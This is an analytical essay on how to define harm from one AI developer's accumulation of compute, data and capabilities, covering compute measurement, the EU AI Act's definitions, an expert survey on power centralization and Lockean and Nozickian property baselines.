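# Defining Harm from One AI Developer's Accumulation of Compute, Data and Capabilities

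## Accumulation, harm and the need for a baseline

AI developers are organisations that train artificial intelligence models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the largest. To build better models, developers gather data for the models to learn from and compute, which is the processing power that trains and runs them, including the chips, memory and electricity behind it. They use both to produce capabilities, meaning what their systems can do, including systems they have not released. Accumulation is the growth of one developer's compute, data or capabilities, as distinct from what it does with them.

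Some writers hold that accumulation harms other people. Vipra and Myers West (2023), in *Computational Power and AI*, a primer from the AI Now Institute, argue that concentrated compute lets dominant firms extract rents from the consumers and small businesses that depend on them. Part of that claim can be checked by looking at prices and contracts, but the rest requires a comparison. A small business that pays a steep price for AI services may still be better off than it was before anyone sold them, but worse off than it would be with ten sellers to choose from. Whether the seller has harmed it depends on which of these two situations is the baseline, the situation with which the actual one is compared.

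### Measuring compute, data and capabilities

Vipra and Myers West list three meanings of "compute": the number of calculations a task takes, the hardware alone, and the whole stack of hardware and software. The number of calculations is measured in floating point operations, or FLOP, each a single step of arithmetic. Hardware capacity is measured in FLOP per second. Lawmakers have mostly used the number of calculations. *Article 51* of the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The largest training run in a summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the inputs to AI, is for xAI's model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or fifty times the threshold.

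A training run ends, though, and what a developer piles up from year to year is capacity. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* expresses capacity in H100-equivalents, after a widely used Nvidia chip:

capacity = sum over chip types of (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations of that chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 chip can perform about 2.3 times as many such operations as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

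Peak speed is a crude measure of a chip's usefulness, and other measures can give very different results. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reported two Epoch AI measurements of the growth in the world's stock of chips between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026. The stock grew 2.6 times by peak 8-bit operations, but 4.6 times by an index of how many requests the chips could serve at once when models carry out long tasks on a user's behalf. Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up half of the stock on the peak measure and about 73% on the index. A developer with mostly Blackwell chips therefore has a larger share of the world's compute on the index than on the peak measure. The index is also imperfect, since one Blackwell system reached only about half the calculated throughput when checked with a real model.

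Outsiders also use electricity and money to estimate computing capacity. OpenAI has disclosed about 0.2 gigawatts of data-centre power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Neither measure tracks capacity exactly, because newer chips do more per watt and per dollar.

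Data is harder to measure in a way that bears on harm. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act mentions the quality or size of a data set, "for example measured through tokens" (words or pieces of words). A token count doesn't show whether anyone else has the same text. A trillion tokens copied from public websites count the same as a trillion tokens of private customer records, although a competitor can collect only the public text.

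Developers and regulators measure capabilities mainly with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A lead can also be expressed in time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed models by four months since January. In cyber capabilities the gap was six to seven months, according to an October entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Both figures compare groups of models, so little can be inferred from them about any single developer, and they exclude any system that a developer has kept secret.

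### Who holds AI compute, and who uses it

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, or about 5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than half. The article calls these figures tentative. One source of uncertainty is how long chips take to install. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by then, of which about 16 million were running if installation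 takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. OpenAI's 1.7 million comes to 8.5% of the chips sold, 11% of the 16 million or 14% of the 12 million.

The compute a developer owns can differ from the compute it uses because so much compute is rented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) explains that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent most of it from cloud companies. Google rents out much of its stock and uses some of the rest for things like recommendations, so Google DeepMind used an estimated 1.6 million H100-equivalents (plausible range 1.0 to 2.5 million), about a third of what its parent owned. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent its whole Colossus 1 data centre, around 300,000 H100-equivalents, to its competitor Anthropic.

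Compute should count toward a developer's accumulation if the developer can decide what the chips do, even if it doesn't own them. If only ownership counted, OpenAI and Anthropic could accumulate hardly any compute, though they are two of the largest users in the world. This test doesn't settle some cases, such as when a cloud company runs a developer's models for its own customers on chips the developer cannot redirect to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that the choice of whom to credit with such chips may shift the estimate of a developer's compute by around 10% to 25%.

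Accumulation can also mean a growing amount or a growing share. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, a developer that tripled its computing capacity each year would have a growing amount but a shrinking share. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world's stock about tripled, so both its amount and its share grew.

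Holding a resource is also different from exercising the power it gives. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs discuss the extreme case, in which a small group uses AI to disempower most people and entrenches the result. They treat acquiring power and using it to disempower others as separate components, and they hold that AI-derived power causes harm only once it is exercised. Concentration among AI developers also doesn't determine who exercises that power. *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates concentration in developing models, in providing services and in controlling what the systems do. A few companies can build nearly all the best models while many users decide what tasks the models carry out.

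The condition that power must be exercised fits political power better than it fits chips, because nobody else can have a chip that a developer holds, even if it sits unused in a warehouse.

### Rival and non-rival goods

A good is rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it. Compute is rival because a chip running one developer's job at full load cannot run another's at the same time. If supply is short, a buyer who gets chips leaves fewer for everyone else, whatever it does with them.

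Data is different because it is non-rival. As Jones and Tonetti (2020) point out in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, many firms can use a person's medical records or driving data at the same time. Copying a text takes nothing from the other people who hold it. In a column on the same research, Jones and Tonetti extend the point to trained models, noting that the same algorithm can serve one hospital or a thousand.

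Others can still lose when one firm accumulates data, because a non-rival good can be withheld from them. Jones and Tonetti argue that firms may hoard data because they fear that a newcomer will displace them, and that society then forgoes the gains from wider use. In that case other firms are worse off because the holder excludes them, not because it has used the data up. The Center for Growth and Opportunity, a research centre, cautions that the paper's policy conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The caution has some force, because if another firm gets a copy, the holder keeps its records but loses the advantage of being the only firm to have them.

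Capabilities are partly rival and partly non-rival. A model's trained parameters are a file that a developer can copy without losing the original, but running the model takes chips, which are rival. A lead over other developers lasts only as long as they lack what the leader has.

### The parts of a claim of harm

The pieces fit into one schema:

A developer's accumulation of a resource harms a person in a particular interest at a particular time if the person is then worse off in that interest than in a given baseline scenario.

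Let *a* be how well B actually stands in interest I at time t, and *w* how well B stands in the same interest in the baseline. The loss is *w* − *a*, and there is harm if it is greater than zero. This comparison doesn't establish whether D caused the loss, which requires a separate test.

The claim "Large developers' hoarding of compute harms everyone else" leaves most of the slots empty, including B, the party harmed. B may be a rival developer, a customer, a worker or a member of the public who has never used an AI system, and one purchase can help some of them while harming others. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half for inference, which means running finished models for its roughly one billion users. Chips that a smaller rival could not get may be the reason a student gets an answer in two seconds rather than ten. A single verdict on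 "everyone else" would hide both the rival's loss and the student's gain.

Even a single person's interests can conflict. A customer may get a better service for less money but give up privacy. A worker may do the job faster with the developer's tools, then find that the employer wants fewer workers. If a definition of harm mentions only "welfare" or "interests", readers have to decide for themselves how to weigh such gains and losses, and they can reach different conclusions from the same facts.

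The date of measurement matters because chip supply changes. With world capacity more than tripling in a year, a rival that cannot get chips in March may have all it wants by the following spring. It has lost something if harm is measured in March, but a year later it may have lost nothing in access to chips. It may still have lost customers who went elsewhere in the meantime, though that loss affects a separate interest.

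When people give an example, they fill the other slots at least roughly. They tend to leave the last one, W, blank, perhaps because the comparison each of them has in mind seems too obvious to state.

### Seven baselines in one invented example

In a hypothetical example, five users, including D and B, share a market with 100 units of compute. The total stays fixed to keep the arithmetic simple. D buys heavily, and B ends with 6 units. The interest at stake is B's access to compute after D has finished buying.

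| Baseline | The situation compared with B's actual one | B's units in the baseline | Result for B, who has 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior-state | How B stood before D's accumulation | 10 | Loss of 4 |
| Absence | How B would stand had D not accumulated and nobody taken its place | 9 | Loss of 3 |
| Replacement | How B would stand had D held back and others taken what it left | 6 | No loss |
| No-ownership | How B would stand if nobody privately owned compute | 2 | Gain of 4 |
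| Equal-share | How B would stand if the five users divided the compute equally | 20 | Loss of 14 |
| Entitlement | What B has a right to, in this case under a contract | 8 | Loss of 2 |
| Sufficiency | The fixed minimum B needs in order to work | 5 | No harm |

B had 10 units before D started buying, but other users were growing too, and B would have fallen to 9 without D, so the absence baseline gives a smaller loss than the prior-state baseline. In the replacement case, another buyer was waiting with the same money and plans, so D's restraint would not have helped B. The 2 units under no-ownership are based on a guess that people would share poorly, and that B would get very little use out of the machines with no owner to keep them running and manage the queue. Someone who expects people to share well would choose a higher number, which could turn the gain into a loss.

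The no-ownership row is familiar from disputes in property theory over the Lockean proviso, the condition that taking something as property must not leave others worse off. AI companies make a similar comparison when they discuss marginal risk, the risk a model adds relative to a chosen baseline.

D's purchases and B's 6 units are the same in every row. B loses between 2 and 14 units on four of the baselines and loses nothing on the other three, including no-ownership, where B gains 4 units.

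## What laws, company policies and risk lists now count as harm

Lawmakers and risk researchers have had to fill in most of this schema, knowingly or not. The main law in the European Union is the AI Act. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the Act's definitions, and Article 51 contains the compute presumption, which helps determine which models carry the heaviest duties. The Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) a way to meet those duties. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts how much damage 24 kinds of AI risk, including the concentration of power, might do by 2030.

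| Text | What brings it into play | Whose loss counts | Size of loss | Baseline, stated or implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, "serious incident" | An incident or malfunction of an AI system | People, property, the environment, critical infrastructure | One death or one breach of fundamental-rights law; other damage must be serious | The same world without the malfunction; for rights, entitlement |
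| AI Act, "widespread infringement" | An unlawful act or omission | The collective interests of individuals in several countries | No minimum loss, but a minimum number of countries | Entitlement |
| AI Act, "systemic risk" | The capabilities of the most advanced models | The public, society as a whole, the EU market | A "significant impact" | None stated; arguably, what weaker models already make possible |
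| AI Act, compute presumption | More than 10^25 operations in training one model | Nobody's in particular | None | None |
| Code of Practice, safety chapter | A major decision about a model, such as its release | The public and society | More risk than the developer's framework accepts | As for systemic risk |
| "Power centralization" in the expert survey | AI-driven concentration of power and resources | Society, through inequality | Five levels, from negligible to catastrophic | A fair distribution, left undefined |

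In four of the six rows, the harm starts with a model, an AI system or a decision about one. The exceptions are widespread infringement, which starts with a breach of the law, and power centralization. The power centralization row is the only one that mentions concentration, and it comes from a survey, which doesn't oblige anyone to act.

### Harm as an incident

The AI Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Article 3 defines 68 terms, but harm is not one of them, so readers have to infer what counts from related terms. The most specific of these is "serious incident", which means an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the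 environment.

If a hospital's diagnostic system fails and a patient dies, an investigator decides whether the failure led to the death by asking how the patient would have fared had the system worked. The developer has the same chips, data and unreleased models in both cases, so its accumulation cancels out of the subtraction *w* − *a*. If forty hospitals depend on the same developer and the same fault kills a patient in each, the definition covers all forty deaths but not the dependence that made them happen together. The words "directly or indirectly" allow for a long chain of causes, but the chain must still start with an incident or a malfunction, so a large purchase of chips doesn't count.

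The fundamental-rights part of the definition instead uses the entitlement baseline, which compares what happened to a person with what the law entitles her to. If a hiring system rejects an applicant because of her ethnicity, the breach is enough, and she doesn't have to show that she would otherwise have got the job. A developer's size could in principle count as harm on this baseline, but only if some law gave people a right against a developer being that large.

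The same condition limits "widespread infringement", the Act's broadest statement about whose interests matter. The term covers any act or omission that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms, or is likely to harm, their collective interests across several member states. It is an exception to the pattern of harm by incident because it doesn't require a machine to fail or a particular victim to come forward. But unless competition law forbids the purchase, a developer that buys chips at the market price breaks no law, so the definition doesn't apply however much its customers or rivals lose.

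### Systemic risk and the reach of a model

"Systemic risk" is more closely related to accumulation, because a developer usually needs a lot of compute and data to build the models it covers. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale across the value chain. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

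Article 3 gives no baseline for judging whether an effect is "negative", though the word "specific" may supply part of one. If last year's weaker models already let a novice write a certain kind of malware, that danger is arguably not specific to the most advanced models, and only the danger that new models add would count. Under this reading, the definition resembles the marginal-risk comparison that AI companies use. A regulator could instead ask whether advanced models pose the danger at all.

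Because capability is measured against the most advanced models, a developer that pulls far ahead could be the only one whose models meet the definition on capability, as its rivals' models may no longer match the frontier. The law would then apply on capability because of the developer's lead, but it still wouldn't treat that lead as a loss to rivals, since the duties that follow concern what the leader's model might do to the public.

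The Act comes nearest to counting size itself when it considers a model's reach. Recital 111, an explanatory passage that accompanies the articles, mentions the number of business and end users among the grounds on which the European Commission may designate a model. A model on which half of Europe's firms depended could qualify largely on its popularity. Read literally, the impact on the market doesn't even have to be negative, although "risk" presumably implies that something could go wrong. This is another partial exception to the pattern, because no incident has to occur. It is only partial because users are counted for one model at a time, so a developer with ten moderately popular models could have more reach in total and attract less attention. The text also attaches no figure to "significant" and doesn't compare the users' situation with one in which they had other suppliers.

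The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, a gap that matters more for accumulated capabilities. A developer could build a system much more capable than anything on sale and use it only to speed up its own research. The developer's capabilities, in the sense that includes unreleased systems, would have grown, but the definition of systemic risk would not apply until the developer moved toward placing the system on the market.

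### What a training threshold counts

The compute presumption sets a threshold for the operations used on a single model, not for the compute a developer accumulates. The threshold was still 10^25 operations in the European Commission's text of 27 July 2026. Under Recital 111, the count includes all computation meant to improve the model before deployment: the main training run, the generation of synthetic data and later fine-tuning.

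A developer that trains five separate models with 8 × 10^24 operations each has used 4 × 10^25 in all, four times the threshold, yet none of the five models triggers the presumption. A much smaller company that puts 1.2 × 10^25 into a single model does trigger it. The Commission can still designate any of the five models on other grounds, but the threshold alone ranks the two companies in the wrong order if the aim is to find out which has accumulated more.

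The threshold is also low relative to a leading developer's compute. If each of OpenAI's 1.7 million H100-equivalents delivered 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second (a round figure assumed for illustration), together they would pass 10^25 operations in about four hours. A developer with a hundredth of the chips would need about seventeen days. The presumption would apply equally to both developers' models, since both would be above the threshold.

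Only compute used for training counts toward the threshold, which leaves out both inference and idle chips. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, points out that widely used systems can use several orders of magnitude more compute for inference than for training. Large inference capacity lets a developer run many copies of a model in parallel, and some techniques get better answers from the same model by using more compute on each request. A developer with many chips can therefore gain considerable capability without getting closer to the threshold.

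Several other gaps weaken training compute even as a measure of what a single model can do:

- Improvements after the main training run can be worth as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some are worth more than twentyfold. They need few operations, so including fine-tuning in the total, as the EU does, barely moves it. A model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations could perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10^25 and stay below the line.
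- Better algorithms have been worth a doubling of the training budget about every nine months. At that rate, three years of progress would let a developer match a 10^25 model with about 6 × 10^23 operations. The Commission has the power to change the threshold for this reason.
- Some dangerous models are small. When researchers turned MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules, toward finding toxic ones, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours.

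A training-compute threshold is still a reasonable way for a safety law to filter models. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, an outsider can verify the figure afterwards, and small companies and universities rarely come near the threshold. The article recommends using a threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, and says that training compute doesn't precisely indicate how harmful a model may be. But it would be a mistake to treat the threshold as a measure of how much compute one company may hold before others are worse off.

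Earlier American proposals used the same unit. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for a model, or 10^23 for one trained mainly on biological sequences. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed, also started at 10^26 and treated a model as a separate one if someone fine-tuned it with more than 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the executive order, cloud companies, which hold far more compute than most developers, were to check who their foreign customers were and report on them. The proposed rule concerned foreign customers training large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. These duties addressed what customers might train and did not consider the cloud companies' own share of the world's chips.

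### The Code of Practice and company frameworks

The Code of Practice sets out a procedure for managing systemic risk. The code is voluntary, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, and its safety chapter applies only to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. A company that signs commits to writing a framework for keeping such risks acceptable. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that at each major decision, such as releasing a model or starting a large training run, the company then identifies and examines the risks that might arise from the model.

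Signatories start from a list of risk types that covers public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and societal well-being. ALLAI's examples run from major accidents to harm to democratic processes. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, by the law firm BCLP, says the list is not exhaustive and describes how the Code traces risks to sources in a model's capabilities, such as a capability for cyberattack. A conscientious signatory could therefore decide that its model threatens democratic processes by giving one company too much influence, and record that as a systemic risk, but it would still have to trace the danger to the model. A plan to lock up next year's chip supply is a decision about inputs, which isn't the kind that ALLAI describes as triggering the procedure.

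The Code's reporting deadlines apply to incidents. BCLP notes that a developer must report to the EU's AI Office within two days if its model has led to serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. A regulator can set these deadlines because an incident has a date, whereas accumulation goes on for years and no particular day marks when a developer came to hold too much.

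Developers also publish their own frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) compares the Code's procedure for identifying risks with five of them, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. These policies generally tie a company's precautions to what a model can do or how people might misuse it. Under them, the company's total holdings matter mainly because they can be used to build the next model.

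An "acceptable" risk standard limits how much risk a developer may impose, whereas a baseline defines what counts as being worse off. Two companies could agree that a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious harm is acceptable and still disagree about whether a start-up that cannot get chips has been harmed.

### Concentration under fundamental rights

A developer's size might also count as harm under European law if it violated rights in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Marciniak (2026) considers this in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* and concludes that concentration is not in itself a violation. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they carry out EU law. It doesn't let citizens bring a claim over every business decision a private company makes.

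Marciniak nevertheless thinks that concentration can put rights at risk, and that the danger is greatest when a service is important for taking part in economic or social life, its provider is hard to replace, the provider's decisions are opaque, and the people affected have no effective way to get those decisions reviewed. An example would be a small clinic that runs its records, scheduling and diagnosis through one company's models and has its account suspended with no explanation and no way to appeal.

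These conditions describe a person's relationship to a provider, and they can all be true even while the clinic's account works perfectly. Marciniak doesn't require anything to happen first, so he goes further than Stead and Hobbs, for whom AI-derived power does harm only once someone exercises it. But he keeps the older distinction between a risk to someone's practical enjoyment of a right and a legally established violation, and he treats dependence as a risk.

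On public-interest research, Marciniak's argument does contain a recognisable baseline, which is sufficiency. University researchers without industrial quantities of compute may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their best models, even though nobody restricts their freedom to publish. Marciniak rejects any general entitlement to unlimited computing resources. He asks whether public-interest researchers keep enough capacity to test claims, identify risks and develop alternatives without depending on the firms they are evaluating. Whether a university has a complaint under this baseline depends only on whether it has enough compute for those tasks, regardless of how much a developer has or how much the university's own supply has grown.

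The evidence for this is uneven. The article is a narrative review, so Marciniak chose sources that illustrated a mechanism and did not try to measure how often it operates. The article shows how a claim about accumulation could be framed in terms of rights, but it doesn't cite a court that has accepted such a claim.

### Power centralization in a survey of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues took their 24 risks from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a database that sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. The relevant entry is "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". It covers AI concentrating power and resources in certain entities or groups, especially those that own or have access to powerful AI systems, which leads to unfairly distributed benefits and more inequality in society.

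The study used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions several times and sees its members' anonymous answers and reasons in between. There were three rounds, from September to November 2025. The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed every round. Each rated severity only for the risks they claimed to know about, which for power centralization meant 80 people. They spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) for the five years to September 2030. If *p₁* to *p₅* are the probabilities of the five levels, the severity score is the average level:

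severity = 1 × *p₁* + 2 × *p₂* + 3 × *p₃* + 4 × *p₄* + 5 × *p₅*

The experts did this for two scenarios. Under business as usual, organisations and governments carry on as they are and add no AI-specific measures. Under pragmatic mitigations, they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies.

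Power centralization scored 3.47 out of 5 under business as usual, between substantial and severe. That put it fourth, but the top five all scored between 3.44 and 3.49, so their order means little. The panel's mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was 18.0%, with a 95% confidence interval from 12.1% to 24.8%. Under pragmatic mitigations it fell to 11%, while the figure for competitive dynamics, in which developers race and release unsafe systems, fell from 16.6% to 7%. The experts apparently thought that ordinary policy could do more about a race than about power centralization. One of them explained that pragmatic mitigations are aimed at safety rather than competition, and that antitrust moves slowly.

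These probabilities are probably too high as forecasts. The panel gave all 24 risks more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations, so some of the 11% may reflect a tendency to rate every risk high. Saeri and colleagues say that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may worry more than other experts do, and that specialists tend to assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than proven forecasters do. Power centralization is also one of the risks with no historical record to calibrate against. The relative results are more useful, especially that power centralization was still one of the five risks above 10% after mitigation. Of all the experts, 23.5% included it among the three risks that concerned them most, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%.

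The larger difficulty in defining harm is that the entry and the severity scale make different comparisons. "Unfair" and "inequitable" are about shares, but the entry gives no standard for a fair share, which might be an equal one, one in proportion to contribution, or whatever people would receive in a competitive market. The severity scale is mostly about absolute losses. A financial catastrophe is a loss of more than $100 billion, and a physical one is more than a million deaths. Suppose AI doubles everyone's income by 2030 and multiplies the income of one developer's owners by a thousand. This would be a very clear case of what the entry describes, but the scale's financial column would rate it as negligible because nobody has lost money.

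An expert who thought this outcome very bad would have to rate it under another part of the scale, most likely democratic norms. The severe level there is a breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover, and the catastrophic level is global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in. Both levels describe what someone does with concentrated power. So even in the one text in the table that names accumulation, its severity depends largely on what happens afterwards.

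In their written reasons, the experts filled the remaining slots differently. One cited the combined weight of the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 share index, which that expert put at 38% and rising. This compares the present with the past but doesn't identify anyone who is worse off. Another wrote that the global South lacks the North's AI resources and so falls behind it, which compares people at the same moment. A third expected AI companies to put surplus wealth into land and housing, pricing out poorer buyers. A fourth thought incumbents could use their hold on compute and distribution to pressure start-up laboratories into closing or selling cheaply. The resulting losses to shareholders and creditors might be between $100 million and $10 billion, which is "severe" on the scale.

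Saeri and colleagues published these comments as representative excerpts, so we can't tell how many of the 80 reasoned in each way. The 18.0% is an average over all of them, including both people who count investors' losses as harm and people who are concerned about families who cannot buy a house. A policy that protected start-ups from incumbents could do nothing for those families.

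## Baselines from the theory of property

The survey did not give the experts who rated power centralization a baseline for comparison, so each had to pick one. Philosophers of property have argued over the same choice for centuries. They ask when one person may take something that others had been free to use. A common answer is that she may if it leaves nobody else worse off, but they disagree about which baseline to use in judging that.

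### Locke's condition

The English philosopher John Locke made the oldest worked attempt at a baseline in Book II of *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He assumes that the earth belongs to everyone in common and that people each own their bodies and their labour. Someone who picks up acorns under an oak mixes her labour with them and so makes them hers, at least where there is "enough, and as good, left in common for others". This condition is called the Lockean proviso.

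Locke's example of harmless taking is a man who drinks from a river. Cohen (1986), in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*, notes that nobody else would have been better off if the man had not drunk. While water is plentiful, the choice of baseline doesn't matter, because his drink leaves others no worse off than they were the day before, or than they would have been if he had stayed at home or somebody else had drunk instead. It starts to matter when water is scarce.

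Philosophers also disagree about what Locke's words require. Hillel Steiner takes them to give each person a similar bundle of natural resources, which is an equal-share baseline. Cohen replies that Locke wants takers to leave others as much as those others had before, not just as much as the taker took. Suppose ten herders can all graze the same 100 acres. On Steiner's reading the first herder may fence off ten acres, but on Cohen's she may not, because the other nine would then have less land to graze.

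*The Lockean Proviso* (1982) reports Judith Thomson's argument that Locke meant the proviso as a sufficient condition for acquiring property, not a necessary one. If she is right, someone who leaves enough and as good for others acquires property legitimately, but someone who leaves less may do so too. The proviso could therefore show that a purchase harmed nobody, but not that it did harm.

### Nozick's weaker version

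Good land runs out, which creates a problem for Locke that the American philosopher Nozick (1974) works through in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Let Z be the first person to find nothing left worth taking. Y took the last piece and so worsened Z's position, which violated Locke's proviso. X, who took the piece before that, left Y with nothing Y could rightfully take, so X violated it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier claimant back to A, the first person who ever claimed anything, so nobody could ever have acquired a permanent right to land in a world where it will one day run out.

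Nozick thinks this argument is too quick because taking property can make others worse off in two ways. When Y fences the last field, Z loses the chance to claim a field of her own. She may also lose the free use of a field where she used to graze her cow. A strict proviso counts both losses, while a weaker one counts only the second. The weaker one stops the regress because Z may still have plenty to use even when nothing is left to claim. Nozick adopts a proviso close to the weaker one, under which taking a thing creates no permanent property right if it worsens the position of others who are no longer free to use it.

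This leaves out some familiar complaints. Z cannot complain that she has fewer chances to acquire property, and a shoemaker cannot complain when a newcomer gathers leather, makes shoes and wins half of his customers. The shoemaker is worse off because of competition, not because he can no longer use the leather.

An owner can also satisfy Nozick's proviso by compensating the people who would otherwise lose. Cohen imagines someone who fences off a public beach, charges a dollar a day, and picks up the litter every night. If every visitor would rather pay for the clean beach than use the dirty one for free, the fence satisfies the proviso. Every visitor must prefer the clean beach because one person's gain doesn't make up for another's loss.

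Cohen argues that Nozick's argument relies on compensation more than Nozick noticed. In a country where all the land is private, people who own none have lost the free use of all of it. Nozick wants to defend this kind of society, but it satisfies even the weaker proviso only if wages and cheaper goods make up for each person's loss.

### Water holes, medicines and patents

Nozick tests his proviso on a series of cases. In the first, a person who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for the water. The same limit applies if he rightfully owned one of several water holes and the others dried up, even though he did nothing to cause it. A footnote adds that the case would be different if his own hole survived because he had taken special precautions.

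In the second case, someone takes some of the world's drinkable water and buys the rest. If nobody may take all of it, then nobody may do this either, even if the sellers acquired their water lawfully. The first taking and all the later purchases together make up the violation. Nozick doubts that this would ever happen, because each purchase raises the price of what remains. But he can imagine a buyer making secret bids to all the owners at once, while each owner expects to restock from the others.

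Nozick treats a medical researcher who makes a new drug from common chemicals very differently. She may sell only on her own terms, even to patients who will die without the drug. They can get the same chemicals she used, and her work did not make those chemicals scarce. Nozick concludes that the proviso concerns how someone's taking affects others, not whether one person ends up holding something that everyone needs.

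An intermediate case is someone who finds a natural substance in a remote place, discovers that it cures a disease and takes all of it. At first nobody is worse off, because nobody else would have found it. As the years pass, it becomes more likely that someone would have. Nozick suggests that the finder's rights might therefore be limited, perhaps by restricting his right to bequeath the substance. Similarly, he thinks a patent should not stop someone who independently makes the same invention from using it. Because independence is hard to establish once the invention is public, he proposes a time limit as a rough substitute, about as long as independent discovery would have taken.

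### The cases applied to chips, data and capabilities

Nozick wrote about water and medicine, so any verdict on AI extends his cases and is not his own view. The proviso fits chips badly at first, because it protects people who lose the freedom to use something unowned, and a chip has an owner from the day it is made. His case about buying up the whole supply of a good applies better. Each purchase in that case may be lawful even though the total violates the proviso, and this is closer to the problem of accumulation than anything in the EU's AI Act.

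Every developer today would probably still pass the test set by this case. None of them holds close to all of the world's compute, and a lack of chips does not threaten a company the way a lack of water threatens a person's life. If a developer outbids a start-up for next year's chips, the start-up loses a chance to acquire something, which is one of the losses that Nozick excludes.

By the reasoning of the water hole case, the verdict could reverse overnight if a cyberattack disabled every data centre except one developer's and hospitals could not function without it. The developer would not be entitled to charge them whatever it liked, even though it had not caused the shortage. Nozick's footnote suggests that this limit might not apply if the data centre survived because the developer had spent heavily on security.

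Copying public web pages is like buying common chemicals, because other developers can still get the same pages. But if a site that was open to everyone's software signs an exclusive deal and closes to all but one paying developer, the others lose free use of something they had been using, which is the kind of loss that counts under the weaker proviso. The proviso doesn't fit this case exactly, because the site already had an owner, who may have had every right to close it.

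A capability that a developer builds for itself resembles the researcher's drug. Refusing to sell access to it would not worsen anyone's position, however badly they wanted it. But the researcher's freedom to refuse depends on her ingredients being easy to get. If the developer needed chips that were in short supply, a rival may have a complaint about the developer taking the chips, but not about it withholding the capability.

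The patent case suggests that if competitors would have developed the same capability within a year, an exclusive right to it should last about a year. Most AI developers rely on secrecy, though, which doesn't forbid others to make the same discovery independently, so Nozick's time limit would rarely apply. It would matter if a developer also controlled the inputs that others needed to catch up.

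The period would also be hard to estimate. The lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is a poor guide, because developers who were catching up could see what the closed models did and knew it was possible. Without that knowledge, discovery might have taken much longer.

### A world without property, or without one holding

Nozick leaves open where the baseline is, so it is unclear whether anyone falls below it in these cases. He writes that setting it "needs more detailed investigation" than he can give. He would like an estimate of how much income comes from land and raw materials and how much from human action, since this would show how much room there is for different theories of the baseline. A few pages later, he says that the baseline is so low, compared with what a society with private property produces, that the proviso could apply only in a catastrophe. Cohen asks how this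 confident remark can be reconciled with the earlier one.

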